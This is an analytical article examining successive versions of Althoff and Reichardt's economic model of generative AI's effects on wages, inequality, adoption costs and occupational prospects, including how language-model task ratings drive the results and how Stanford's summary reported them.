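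Language models can evidently tell demanding occupations from undemanding ones, though they may have seen O*NET's public ratings in training. A correlation can also be high when all the ratings are too high. In the paper's charts, the language models' averages for math run from about 2 to 6, while O*NET's run from about 0 to 4. The model gives all five skills the same distribution among beginners, so inflated math requirements would make workers look less qualified than they are and give AI more shortfalls to remove.

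Two economists rated 200 combinations of tasks and skills for a single occupation, their own. The average of their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of the language models' ratings. This is about as good as one could hope for, since the two economists' ratings had a correlation of only 0.66 with each other. It is unknown whether language models would do as well for roofers or nurses, whose jobs people write less about.

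The economists also rated the same items on the assumption that workers have AI, and the correlation was almost as high, at 0.68. This supports the simplification ratings less than it seems to, because tasks that require a lot of skill without AI mostly still require more than others with it. Two raters who agree on how much skill tasks require without AI will therefore largely agree on how much they require with it, even if they have quite different views about how much AI changes each task. A better test would compare the raters' estimates of that change. Althoff and Reichardt offer some evidence about changes from job postings, where the language of expertise has declined more in occupations with higher simplification ratings.

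The main automation ratings agree on 89 percent of tasks with those in a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024, which supplied the five-step scale. Two raters who each labeled about a fifth of tasks automatable at random would agree on 66 percent, so chance alone doesn't explain the agreement. But GPT-4 produced the automation labels in that study, and language models may make the same mistakes about what a job involves.

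The experiments are a harder test because they measured what people did. Althoff and Reichardt list 20 of them, nine on programming. The language model's rating for all nine is a time saving of 30 percent. The measured effects also average 30 percent, but they range from a gain of 65 percent to a loss of 19 percent among experienced developers working on their own projects.

The ratings are about right on average but almost useless for predicting which programmers will gain. Of the 20 experiments, 17 get the same rating, 30 percent, and the correlation between rating and result is only about 0.1. Some of the scatter arises because the experiments measured different things (time saved, tasks completed or lines of code) and some had fewer than 30 participants. This problem affects the average wage gain less than the predictions for particular occupations, because the average gain depends mainly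 on the average rating.

Researchers often use ratings of tasks to measure AI's effects. According to O*NET's *AI Impact Review*, most of this research has come from labor economics and computer science, and less from industrial-organizational psychology, the field that studies what jobs require and how well people do them.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

In the November 2025 draft, Althoff and Reichardt used one set of ratings. They now use three sets, each based on prompts that include a short description of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) wrote these descriptions for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public.

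| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles half of those that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
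| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do dishes as fast as people; taxis drive themselves anywhere | Help in any home or factory in the world |
| Tasks rated automatable | 14% | 22% | 37% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how many firms use it. Karger and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if AI could match humans on both cost and reliability. The economists they surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

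In their questionnaire, Karger and colleagues cite a finding from August 2025 that the best AI system succeeded in more than half of its attempts at software tasks that take a professional a little over two hours. By December 2026, the strongest systems often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is much harder than writing a good literature review. In software and research, AI has already passed the slow scenario, four years before the date it describes. It is less clear whether AI has reached the moderate scenario, which requires it to do almost all five-day software jobs as reliably as a person. Robots matter less here, because the prompts are about generative AI.

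In June, Althoff and Reichardt still considered the slow scenario the closest to AI's current capabilities. For a reader at the end of 2026, the moderate and rapid results are more relevant if the ratings reflect the scenario descriptions, which is uncertain. In the rapid scenario, AI is described as surpassing humans "in most cognitive and physical tasks", yet Qwen 2.5 rated only 37 percent of tasks as automatable. In the slow scenario it rated 14 percent, fewer than the 21 percent that GPT-4 had already labeled automatable in the study by Eloundou and colleagues. Given the same rapid description, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss rated 28 percent of tasks differently.

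The descriptions give a language model little information. The slow and moderate ones mention dishwashers, grocery orders and solar cells, but no office work apart from software, so any rating of what such an AI could do for a payroll clerk is a guess. The models used as raters are also dated, since GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 came out in 2024 and gpt-oss in 2025, before most of the progress that the scenarios are meant to cover. Althoff and Reichardt have published their prompts, so anyone could put the same questions to a current model and see how much the answers change.

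## How large are the effects, and why is the figure no longer 21 percent?

The figure that made the news is the lowest of the three that Althoff and Reichardt have published.

| Version | Rise in average wages | Welfare gain for most people starting work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 draft | 24% | 29–35% |
| January 2026 version | 21% | 26–34% |
| June 2026 version, moderate scenario | 28% | 30–42% |

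The June figures in this table leave out the cost of adopting AI. Including it would cut the wage gain to 0.3 percent. In June, Althoff and Reichardt also stopped leading with a single number. Their National Bureau of Economic Research abstract contains no percentage, only the claim that AI narrows inequality and raises average wages in every scenario.

### What changed between the versions

Althoff and Reichardt gave no reason in the January abstract for the drop from 24 to 21 percent. Apart from the number, that abstract differs from November's only in its last sentence, which replaces a comparison between generative AI and robots with a claim about recent labor-market data. They did not explain the rise to 28 percent in June either.

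The November and June figures use identical inputs for workers: the value of each skill, the penalty for falling short, the learning rates and the cost of changing occupation. The two elasticities and the 27 percent saving from automation are also the same, but the assumptions about AI changed.

| | November 2025 draft | June 2026 version, moderate scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model that rated the tasks | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
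| Technology it had to rate | Generative AI, with no scenario | AI after moderate progress to the end of 2030 |
| Working time saved | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Tasks AI can automate | 22.2% | 22.4% |
| Cut in skill requirements | 18.3% | 23.9% |

The 24 and 28 percent figures therefore describe different technologies, as rated by different language models, so the increase does not show that AI turned out to be more useful than the authors had thought. The slow scenario, which they consider closest to current AI, might be a fairer comparison with November, but they state an average wage gain only for the moderate scenario.

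Althoff and Reichardt also changed how they calculate augmentation. In the November draft, they used the time AI saves as a measure of augmentation and mentioned no deduction for simplification. By June, they were subtracting simplification's share of the productivity gain. This change lowers augmentation, while the higher ratings for time saved raise it.

The two changes seem to have nearly cancelled out. In June, augmentation alone raises average wages by 22 percent and automation alone by 8 percent, while simplification alone lowers them by 3 percent. These effects almost exactly multiply to the total:

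1.22 × 1.08 × 0.97 = 1.28

In November, automation added 6 percent and simplification again took away 3 percent. If the effects multiplied in the same way, augmentation would have added about 21 percent, only one point less than in June. Most of the rise from 24 to 28 percent would then come from automation, although the split is approximate because the figures are rounded.

Automation contributes more in June, even though the share of automatable tasks barely changed and the cost saving didn't change at all. This is most likely because Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o classified different tasks as automatable. A fifth of all tasks can make up more or less than a fifth of all work, depending on how many people do those tasks and how important they are in each job.

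The new calculation of augmentation might also explain why the average fell in January. It would have fallen if Althoff and Reichardt had already introduced the deduction by then but kept the November ratings. This is a guess, and the abstract does not confirm it.

Other results changed more between versions than the average wage gain did. In the November version, an extra point of verbal skill reduces a new worker's welfare gain from AI by 3 percent, and math is the only skill that becomes more valuable. In the June version, the figure for verbal skill is 0.8 percent, and math loses value like the other skills. Both versions find large gains at the bottom and almost none at the top, so that broad pattern deserves more weight than any result for a single skill.

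### Who gains

In the June version, Althoff and Reichardt find the largest percentage gains at the bottom of the wage distribution and almost none at the 99th percentile. In the moderate scenario, the 90–10 ratio falls by 24 percent, from 2.96 in the model without AI to about 2.25. It falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario, to about 2.6, and by 33 percent in the rapid scenario, to just under 2.

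A 24 percent fall in the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th requires very unequal raises. If the wage at the 90th percentile rose by 10 percent, for example, the wage at the 10th would have to rise by 45 percent (1.10 / 0.76 = 1.45).

These percentiles are positions in the wage distribution, and different people may hold them in the two economies. A gain of zero at the 99th percentile means that the best-paid workers in the economy with AI earn about as much as the best-paid workers in the economy without it. Some of them may be in other occupations, and someone who would have been near the top without AI may be well below it with AI. The model also fits actual wages worst at the top, so the lack of gains there is one of its less reliable results.

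The fall in inequality does not depend much on the model of demand. The more detailed version, in which occupations supply industries and industries supply broad sectors, produces a very similar distribution of gains and a slightly higher average.

### Different causes for the average and the gap

The two results in the headline have different causes. The rise in average wages comes entirely from augmentation and automation, while the fall in inequality comes entirely from simplification, which slightly lowers average wages.

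The 22 percent average wage gain from augmentation comes fairly directly from the ratings. If AI made everyone 22 percent more productive at everything, relative prices would stay the same and every wage in the economic model would rise by 22 percent. In the actual calculation, AI helps with some tasks more than others, but the average still depends mainly on the language model's estimates of how much time AI would save. The inequality result relies much more on the economic model itself, because it depends on who falls short of which requirements and who moves where.

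Simplification lowers the average wage because people learn less from easier tasks. Based on the exponents in the productivity equation, the loss of skills in the moderate scenario would make an average worker about 7 percent less productive at everything, which outweighs the benefit of easier tasks.

If AI augmented and automated tasks without simplifying them, average wages would rise by about 32 percent (1.22 × 1.08 = 1.32), more than the 28 percent with all three channels. Inequality would rise slightly instead of falling. One reason may be that, according to the November ratings, AI saves the most time on highly skilled tasks. Falling prices pass most of that advantage on to buyers, so wages in well-paid occupations rise only slightly more than in others.

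Someone who expects AI to save a lot of time but leave hard tasks as hard as before should therefore expect higher wages and about the same inequality. In the model, the higher productivity of lower-skill workers explains why the wage gap narrows, but not why the average wage rises.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), which funded the work, blurred this distinction in its summary, *Study: Lower-skilled workers earn more in an AI world*. SIEPR wrote that AI will raise wages for all workers, and most for the lower-skilled, by simplifying many tasks. It is right about who gains most but wrong about why average wages rise.

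### Why welfare rises by more than wages

The June version puts the average welfare gain at 37 percent for people who start work once the economy has fully adjusted, compared with a 28 percent rise in wages. Althoff and Reichardt attribute the difference to lower inequality, since their logarithmic measure of well-being gives more weight to low earners' gains.

Lower inequality probably accounts for only part of the roughly 7 percent difference between the two figures (1.37 / 1.28 = 1.07). If wages follow a log-normal distribution, a fall in the 90–10 ratio from 2.96 to 2.25 is worth about as much as a 4 percent raise.

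Some of the rest may come from how little weight people in the model put on the future. Each year counts for 78 percent as much as the year before, so the first ten years of a career carry about 92 percent of the total weight. At 96 percent, they would carry about 42 percent. Failing to build skills matters most later in a career, in years that get little weight in the welfare figure. The estimated gain would probably be smaller if workers were more patient.

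In the moderate scenario, people already working when AI arrives gain between 15 and 45 percent. Althoff and Reichardt calculate these gains by assuming that AI arrives all at once and without warning, then following prices and careers until the economy settles. Current workers gain less on average than future entrants because many have to change occupation, and their gains are also more unequal. Those with the lowest skills gain the most.

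The gains vary most among workers aged 53 to 64. Some have skills and occupations that suit an economy with AI, while the rest have little time left to benefit from switching occupations. The cost of switching, spread over the rest of a career, is equivalent to about 7 percent of pay for a 26-year-old and 17 percent for someone with two years left to work.

The assumption that AI arrives at once makes older workers' gains look larger than they are likely to be. The moderate scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, when someone who is 60 in 2026 will be about to retire. She would work most of her remaining years before the AI that is supposed to raise her pay was fully available.

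Althoff and Reichardt also removed each channel in turn. Without augmentation, current workers still gain 11 percent on average, but a small group loses. Without automation or without simplification, everyone gains. Even on a pessimistic reading of the ratings, few workers lose in this model, but it does not include unemployment, which is the harm many people expect from AI.

SIEPR's summary applies the 15 to 45 percent range to lower-skilled workers and describes it as the least they stand to earn over a lifetime. In the paper, the range covers current workers generally and is not a minimum. It measures welfare, including the cost of changing occupation, and is not a forecast of anyone's earnings.

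### Is 28 percent a lot?

A gain of 28 percent over 25 years is about 1 percent a year, which is large for a single technology. Althoff and Reichardt compare it with an estimate that information technology has contributed about 16 percent to growth in total.

Althoff and Reichardt also compare their 27.6 percent figure with the forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues. On average, the economists surveyed expected moderate AI progress to raise annual growth from 2.4 to 2.9 percent. Althoff and Reichardt convert this to 23.4 percentage points of additional growth by 2050, which they call close to their own figure.

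But the two numbers measure different things. An economy that starts at 100 in 2025 reaches 181 in 2050 if it grows by 2.4 percent a year, and 204 if it grows by 2.9 percent. The difference is 23 percent of the economy's size in 2025. The model's 27.6 percent is the gain in wages with AI relative to wages without it at the same point. The matching comparison here is 204 to 181, a gain of 13 percent.

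| Forecasters | Annual growth with AI | Additional growth by 2050, as the paper counts it | Size of the economy in 2050 compared with growth of 2.4% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.9% | 23.4 points | 13% larger |
| General public | 3.0% | 28.5 points | 16% larger |
| AI experts | 4.0% | 85.7 points | 47% larger |

(The growth rates for the public and the AI experts are the ones that reproduce the paper's cumulative figures.)

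On a comparable basis, the model's gain is about twice what the economists expect and well below what the AI experts expect. AI adds about 1 percent a year in the model and half a percentage point a year in the economists' forecast. The real gap between the model and the economists is probably wider, because the forecasts are for output and the model's figure is for wages. Output rises more than wages in the model, since part of the revenue goes to pay for AI.

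Some of this gap is to be expected, because the economists were forecasting a particular year, when some firms may still be using little AI. The model describes an economy that has fully adjusted to AI and in which every worker uses it at no cost.

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is far smaller. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the source of the 27 percent cost saving, he put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital) at no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. Althoff and Reichardt explain in a footnote that his automation scenario is conservative and that they also count augmentation. But augmentation cannot explain the whole gap, because automation alone adds 8 percent in their model, more than ten times his total.

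A rule of thumb explains the rest of the difference. The gain from automation is roughly the share of work that AI takes over multiplied by the saving on that work. If AI takes over 22 percent of tasks and saves 27 percent on them, the gain is about 6 percent, not far from the model's 8 percent.

Acemoglu started from a similar share, about a fifth of tasks, but assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only about a quarter of them within ten years. That leaves about 5 percent of tasks and a gain of a little over 1 percent. He then roughly halved that gain because wages are only part of production costs. Althoff and Reichardt's model doesn't make this reduction because labor is the only cost before AI arrives.

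The largest disagreement about automation is therefore over how much of what AI can do will be worth paying for, and how soon. AI has improved a great deal since Acemoglu's estimate of 5 percent of tasks, which now looks low for anything beyond the next few years. But Althoff and Reichardt's 22 percent includes every task that AI could do almost entirely alone, and they assume that using AI is always cheaper than paying a person.

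## What happens if adopting AI is costly?

Althoff and Reichardt calculated the 28 percent average wage gain by assuming that everyone uses AI and that starting to use it costs nothing, but fewer than half of American workers use it for their jobs. The June 2026 version of the paper adds an adoption cost to the model, which cuts the average wage gain in the moderate scenario from 27.6 percent to 0.3 percent. Inequality still falls, but by less.

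### Who uses AI at work

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey about 5,000 American adults each quarter about their AI use. The share of workers who use generative AI for their job rose from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026).

Better-educated and better-paid workers use AI more. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that about 40 percent of workers with a bachelor's degree used it in 2024, compared with 20 percent of those without one. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a similar divide in November 2025, when it asked workers whether they had used AI in their job in the past year. Fifty-nine percent of graduates had, compared with 23 percent of non-graduates, according to *Use of Gen AI in the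 Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The share was 16 percent among people earning less than $50,000 a year and 66 percent among those earning more than $200,000.

Danish data suggest that AI users' higher pay came before their use of AI, so AI may not have caused these gaps. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Workers who used ChatGPT already earned slightly more than their colleagues before it existed. But younger and less experienced workers, who are the most likely to find their tasks too hard, used it more.

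Education explains only a small part of who uses AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked people which of their main tasks they use it for. The task accounts for 11 percent of the variation in the answers. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 percent, while allowing for each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44 percent. People with the same degree and the same task often differ in whether they use AI, for reasons the survey mostly does not measure.

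### When does adoption pay?

In the extended model, a firm decides separately for each worker whether to adopt AI. Using AI costs a share *c* of the worker's output, which stands for the time, training and reorganization it takes to put the technology to use. The firm adopts if

(1 − *c*) · *Y*₁ · *Γ* > *Y*₀

where *Y*₁ is the worker's output with AI, *Y*₀ is their output without it, and *Γ* is the labor share from the wage equation. The cost depends only on how quickly the worker learns. Dividing 1 by 1 − *c* gives the smallest increase in output, after paying for AI, that makes adoption worthwhile.

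| Workers by learning ability | Output lost to adoption | Gain needed for adoption to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowest quarter | 28% | 39% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 35% |
| Third quarter | 24% | 32% |
| Fastest quarter | 22% | 28% |

These thresholds are high. A tool that saves a quarter of working time raises output by a third, which meets the threshold for the faster half of learners but not the slower half.

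In the moderate scenario, AI saves an average of 23.1 percent of the time on the tasks people still do, so output rises by 30 percent. In the earlier example, automation added another 7 percent. Together they raise output by 39 percent (1.30 × 1.07 = 1.39), almost exactly what the slowest learners need to break even. The fastest learners would come out about 8 percent ahead (0.78 × 1.39 = 1.08). At these costs, AI is barely worth using for many workers, and firms will often do without it in occupations where it helps less than average.

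### Where the costs come from

Althoff and Reichardt inferred these losses, which nobody measured directly, from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey waves of June, August and November 2024. They compared AI use among people with different levels of education in the same occupation, using education as a stand-in for learning ability. They then chose the costs that made their model match both these differences and the average level of AI use. For AI's capabilities in 2024, they used the slow scenario.

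The estimated cost is therefore the amount needed to explain why so few people used a tool that, according to the language models' ratings, would have made them much more productive. Lost output is only one possible reason they didn't use it. In the New York Fed's survey, 37 percent of workers said their workplace did not offer AI tools, and another 11 percent said their employer prohibited them.

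Bick and colleagues found that only 8 percent of receptionists use AI, although ratings of what AI can do predict 54 percent. For medical secretaries, the figures are 17 and 61 percent. They suggest that privacy and compliance rules explain part of the gap. If an employer bans AI, Althoff and Reichardt's estimate counts the ban as a high cost of adoption, even though the ban doesn't measure how much output the worker would lose by using AI. Their model also applies the same four costs in every occupation, so it cannot reproduce obstacles specific to clerical or medical work.

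Alternatively, AI may have been less useful in 2024 than the ratings imply. Users in late 2024 told Bick and colleagues that it saved them an average of 5.4 percent of their working hours. If that is close to the truth, a much smaller adoption cost would explain why so few people used it. But the estimated wage gain without adoption costs would then also be too high.

### From 27.6 percent to 0.3 percent

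The average cost of adopting AI is about a quarter of a worker's output. If every worker used AI, average wages would be 4 percent lower than without AI (1.276 × 0.75 = 0.96). They are 0.3 percent higher instead, in part because firms in the model don't use AI where the cost exceeds the gain.

The gain is small even though firms adopt AI only if it raises a worker's output. One reason is that the cost of AI leaves only a narrow margin. Another is that firms in the model ignore learning, so a worker can be slightly more productive with AI this year but end up with lower skills and pay ten years later.

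The 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, to about 2.5 instead of 2.25. AI still reduces inequality because the costs don't differ much between workers. The slowest learners keep 72 percent of their output and the fastest keep 78 percent, which puts the slowest about 8 percent behind when both use AI, but simplification helps lower-skill workers by more than that. Althoff and Reichardt got similar results when they halved or doubled the differences in cost between fast and slow learners, so the fall in inequality doesn't depend on estimating those differences precisely.

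The average wage gain is much more sensitive to the cost of adoption, because it depends on the overall level of that cost. If everyone adopted AI at a cost of 10 percent, average wages would rise by about 15 percent (1.276 × 0.90 = 1.15).

### Higher earners would probably lose

If average wages barely change while the gap between high and low wages narrows, some wages have to fall. Althoff and Reichardt do not discuss these losses, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate. The estimate below assumes that wages follow a log-normal distribution.

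| Position in the wage distribution | Change without adoption costs | Change with adoption costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile | +52% | +12% |
| Median | +33% | +3% |
| 90th percentile | +16% | −5% |
| 99th percentile | +3% | −11% |

The estimate without adoption costs matches Althoff and Reichardt's finding that wages at the 99th percentile hardly change, which suggests the approximation is reasonable. With adoption costs, wages fall in roughly the top third of the wage distribution. The exact numbers are uncertain, especially at the very top.

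Well-paid workers are not protected from these losses just because firms can choose not to use AI. Simplification lowers the price a lawyer can charge for her services, even if she never uses AI herself.

In this case, inequality falls because low wages rise modestly and high wages fall, so the gains no longer reach nearly everyone. Many people would consider this a much less attractive way to narrow the gap.

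The abstract's claim that AI raises average wages in every scenario also looks less certain once adoption costs are included. Althoff and Reichardt give only one average wage figure that includes these costs, a 0.3 percent increase under moderate progress. AI is less useful in the slow scenario, so average wages there may well fall.

### Will the costs come down?

Althoff and Reichardt consider the 0.3 percent figure conservative, because generative AI is a young technology and adopting it should become cheaper. Bick and colleagues found some evidence for this. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs with the same number of tasks. This could be because keen users start earlier. But people whose other tasks lend themselves to AI were also more likely to use it for any given task, which suggests that what they learn on one task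 carries over to others.

Personal computers also spread slowly. In Bick and colleagues' comparison, the share of adults using one rose from 20 percent three years after the release of the IBM PC to 70 percent after 22 years. AI use could grow similarly before the model's economy reaches its steady state.

The strongest reason to think the estimate is too pessimistic is that the adoption rule doesn't account for how long someone has been using AI. Under the rule, a worker loses about a quarter of their output in every year of use, for up to 40 years, but training and reorganization are mostly temporary. In the New York Fed's survey, 19 percent of users said their tasks took longer because they were still learning to use AI, and presumably most of them will have finished learning within ten years.

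If workers instead had to relearn how to use AI every five years, and lost a quarter of their output in each relearning year, the loss would average 5 percent a year. Average wages would then rise by about 21 percent if everyone adopted AI (1.276 × 0.95 = 1.21), which coincidentally matches the figure from January.

Some costs could persist, because new AI systems may keep requiring new training and someone has to check their work even when the systems are familiar. Humlum and Vestergaard told some of the Danish workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Humlum works, these workers then expected larger savings but were no more likely to start using ChatGPT. Lack of information therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to adoption.

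Employers are also doing little to make AI easier for their staff to adopt. Only 16 percent of workers in the New York Fed's survey said their employer offered AI training, and about 61 percent of workers without that training would not give up any pay to get it. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) describes the bank's more recent survey of businesses in its region. More than 60 percent of service firms used AI, up from 40 percent in 2025, but a small share of their workers accounted for most of the use.

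The recent rise in AI use doesn't show that adoption costs have fallen, because AI has become more capable since 2024, and that would increase use even if costs had not changed. Surveys also disagree about how much use has risen. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that it leveled off in the mid-to-high 30 percent range during 2025, while Bick, Blandin and Deming found that it continued to rise.

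The 0.3 percent gain assumes AI as it might be in 2030 but keeps adoption costs at their 2024 level forever. The 27.6 percent gain assumes the same AI with no adoption costs. Neither scenario is likely. If the ratings of AI's usefulness are right, the long-run gain should be closer to 27.6 percent, because most of the effort of learning a tool comes at the start. But if people avoid AI mainly because it helps them less than the ratings imply, more experience with it will not close the gap between the two figures.

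### What Stanford reported

The July 2026 article from Stanford University, a reprint of SIEPR's summary, reported that lower-skilled workers have been slower to take up AI, "but not enough to undo the technology's equalizing effect." It did not mention the 0.3 percent figure.

Stanford's article combines results from two different calculations. AI still reduces inequality when adoption costs are included, but the article's gains of 15 to 45 percent come from the model without them. Althoff and Reichardt report the average wage gain with adoption costs, 0.3 percent, in their introduction, but their abstract mentions only that these costs weaken the fall in inequality. Someone who read only the abstract and Stanford's article would not learn that the costs also remove almost the entire average wage gain.

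## Which occupations and skills would gain or lose?

The predictions for individual occupations leave out adoption costs. In the moderate scenario of the June 2026 version, the wage bill (employment times average wage) grows by about 50 percent in building cleaning and maintenance and in construction, the largest increases among 22 broad groups. It shrinks in office and administrative support and in business and financial operations. Average wages rise by 28 percent and total employment stays the same, so an occupation's wage bill has to grow by 28 percent to keep its share of all wages.

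Among the 93 detailed occupations, Althoff and Reichardt predict the largest increases for life scientists, woodworkers, and metal and plastic workers. Financial clerks, secretaries, and financial specialists rank lowest. In their predictions, some occupations lose more than half their workers.

Most of the losses come from automation. In the November 2025 draft, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do alone has a correlation of −0.86 with the change in the occupation's wage bill, compared with −0.26 for simplification. If AI does 60 percent of the work in an occupation, workers receive 44 percent of the revenue under the paper's formula for the labor share. Cleaners keep nearly all of the revenue from their work because generative AI can do very little of it.

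### More jobs, lower average pay

Employment grows most and average wages fall most in two groups: architecture and engineering, and life, physical and social science. Building cleaning and maintenance, by contrast, loses workers and has the largest rise in average wages. Its wage bill grows by about half while employment falls, so its average wage must rise by more than 50 percent.

Simplification lowers the average wage in engineering because the work requires skills that many people lack, so lower requirements bring in many newcomers. Cleaning had few requirements to lower, and its pay rises as some cleaners leave for other work.

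In the November draft, Althoff and Reichardt ran a regression across the 93 occupations to see how each channel relates to the model's predictions. The table shows the difference in growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more exposure to each channel.

| Channel | Average wage | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Augmentation | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| Automation | +4.7 | −23.9 |
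| Simplification | −24.7 | +24.8 |

The augmentation figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression uses simulated outcomes, so it describes how the model behaves and doesn't test whether the model is right.

When Althoff and Reichardt added indirect simplification through automation to the regression, it mattered about as much as direct simplification. An increase of one standard deviation in indirect simplification was associated with 16 points less wage growth and 17 points more employment growth. In June, they judged the effects of indirect simplification to be small.

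An occupation's average wage can fall without anyone taking a pay cut. Suppose 100 engineers earn $100,000 each, and AI raises their pay to $102,000. Forty technicians who used to earn $50,000 become engineers and earn $75,000. Everyone earns more, but engineers' average wage has dropped to about $94,000.

Averages can also hide losses. If half the people in an occupation leave and the rest earn what they did before, the average wage doesn't change, but those who left have had to start over in another occupation. The predictions for occupations are therefore a poor guide to how a particular engineer or clerk would fare.

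### Radiologists, management analysts and telemarketers

Althoff and Reichardt use these three occupations to illustrate the channels, but their model makes predictions only for the larger groups the occupations belong to. Radiologists, for example, are grouped with other doctors and nurses.

| Group | Employment, November | Average wage, November | Employment, June | Average wage, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
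| Health diagnosing and treating practitioners (includes radiologists) | +28% | +11% | +11% | +27% |
| Business operations specialists (includes management analysts) | −4% | 0% | −3% | 0% |
| All occupations | 0% | +24% | 0% | +28% |

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because he expected AI to replace them within five years. Instead, their employment grew by 23.2 percent between 2016 and 2024, compared with 9.8 percent across all occupations. Their wages grew by 30.1 percent, less than the average of 36.9 percent. They are still very well paid, with an average income in 2025 of $520,000 according to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* or $571,000 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

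In the November draft, augmentation makes radiologists 22 percent more productive, which is close to the median for all occupations, and their exposure to simplification is slightly below the median. The four tasks that AI can automate require less skill on average than the tasks that remain (the 61st percentile of skill requirements, compared with the 78th).

This exposure doesn't explain the prediction very well. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating an occupation's expert tasks raises employment and lowers wages, while automating its inexpert tasks does the reverse. By that rule, automation should reduce the number of radiologists and raise their pay. The November draft predicts many more jobs and below-average wage growth for radiologists' occupational group, so the prediction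 probably reflects the other occupations in the group more than radiologists. In June, Althoff and Reichardt attributed both the extra employment and the slower wage growth mainly to simplification.

Both versions of the paper say the model lines up with what has happened to radiologists. Relative to the average occupation, radiologists' employment rose by about 12 percent between 2016 and 2024, and their wages fell by about 5 percent. The November draft predicts 28 percent more employment for the group and wages about 11 percent lower relative to the average. The June version predicts 11 percent more employment and almost no change in relative wages. The same history is weak support for either prediction because it is used to support both, even though they differ so much. Most of those years also came before ChatGPT, while the predictions are about generative AI.

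Among management analysts, also known as management consultants, automation pushes slightly more people out of the occupation than simplification draws in. In the November ratings, AI lowers the skill level of their tasks by 25 percent, more than in 97 percent of occupations. It can also do three of their 11 tasks alone, and these are among the hardest, such as analyzing data and documenting findings. Much of the remaining work is interviewing people and coordinating with them. The analysts' wages stay flat on average while wages elsewhere rise, so in June they end up about 22 percent lower relative to the overall average (1 / 1.276 = 0.78).

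AI can do all of a telemarketer's tasks alone, so simplification plays little part for them. The model predicts a sharp fall in employment for their group, "other sales and related workers", with no change in relative wages. If the model treated telemarketers as a separate occupation, its wage equation would have no human tasks to add up and the labor share would be zero. The stable relative wage therefore describes other people in the group, while telemarketers would have to find different work. Stanford University reported that AI is "likely to reshape jobs rather than eliminate entire occupations", which is a fair summary for most occupations but not for telemarketing.

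### Do the predictions hold across versions?

The list of losers is fairly stable. Seven of the ten detailed occupations with the worst wage-bill predictions in November, including financial clerks, secretaries and financial specialists, are also in the bottom ten in June. The list of winners is less stable, with only four occupations in the top ten both times. Woodworkers moved from 39th place to second, and air transportation workers fell from tenth to 62nd.

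The most likely reason is the switch to Qwen 2.5's ratings of which tasks AI could automate. The November draft used ratings from GPT-5, a more capable model, so the newer predictions may not be better.

The list of losers is probably more stable than the list of winners, because language models consistently rate AI as able to do a lot of clerical work. Many of the winners are occupations that AI barely affects directly. Their place on the list depends on how many people leave for other work, which depends on the ratings of all the other occupations. For someone choosing a career, the predicted losses in routine office work are more reliable than the predicted gains for woodworkers.

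The wage bill for the radiologists' group rises by 42 percent in the November draft and 41 percent in the June version. Most of the increase comes from employment in the November draft but from wages in the June version, which would mean very different prospects for a medical student.

### Skills and college majors

All five skills lose value in the June version, verbal skill the most and manual and math skill the least. The result for manual skill fits the ratings, in which AI simplifies maintaining, repairing and installing equipment the least. Writing is among the skills it simplifies most.

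Starting skills seem to explain little of the variation in new workers' welfare gains, which range from 30 to 42 percent for most of them. One extra point of verbal skill reduces the gain by 0.8 percentage points, but about two-thirds of beginners are within 0.4 points of each other, which changes the gain by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if all five skills mattered as much as verbal skill, being 0.4 points higher in each would reduce the gain by only 1.6 percentage points. How quickly people learn may explain more of the variation.

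Althoff and Reichardt also combined the changes in skill returns with data on the skills that each of 62 fields of study involves.

| Fields that gain most relative to the average | Fields that lose most |
| --- | --- |
| Mechanics and repair | Political science |
| Engineering | Religion |
| Culinary arts | Women's studies |
| Cosmetology | Sociology |
| Architecture | Philosophy |
| Transportation | Law |

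The top fields all gain more than 1.5 percentage points relative to the average field, and the gap between the top and bottom fields is only about four points. A difference this small is a poor reason to choose engineering over philosophy, especially since the return to math changed sign between two versions of the paper.

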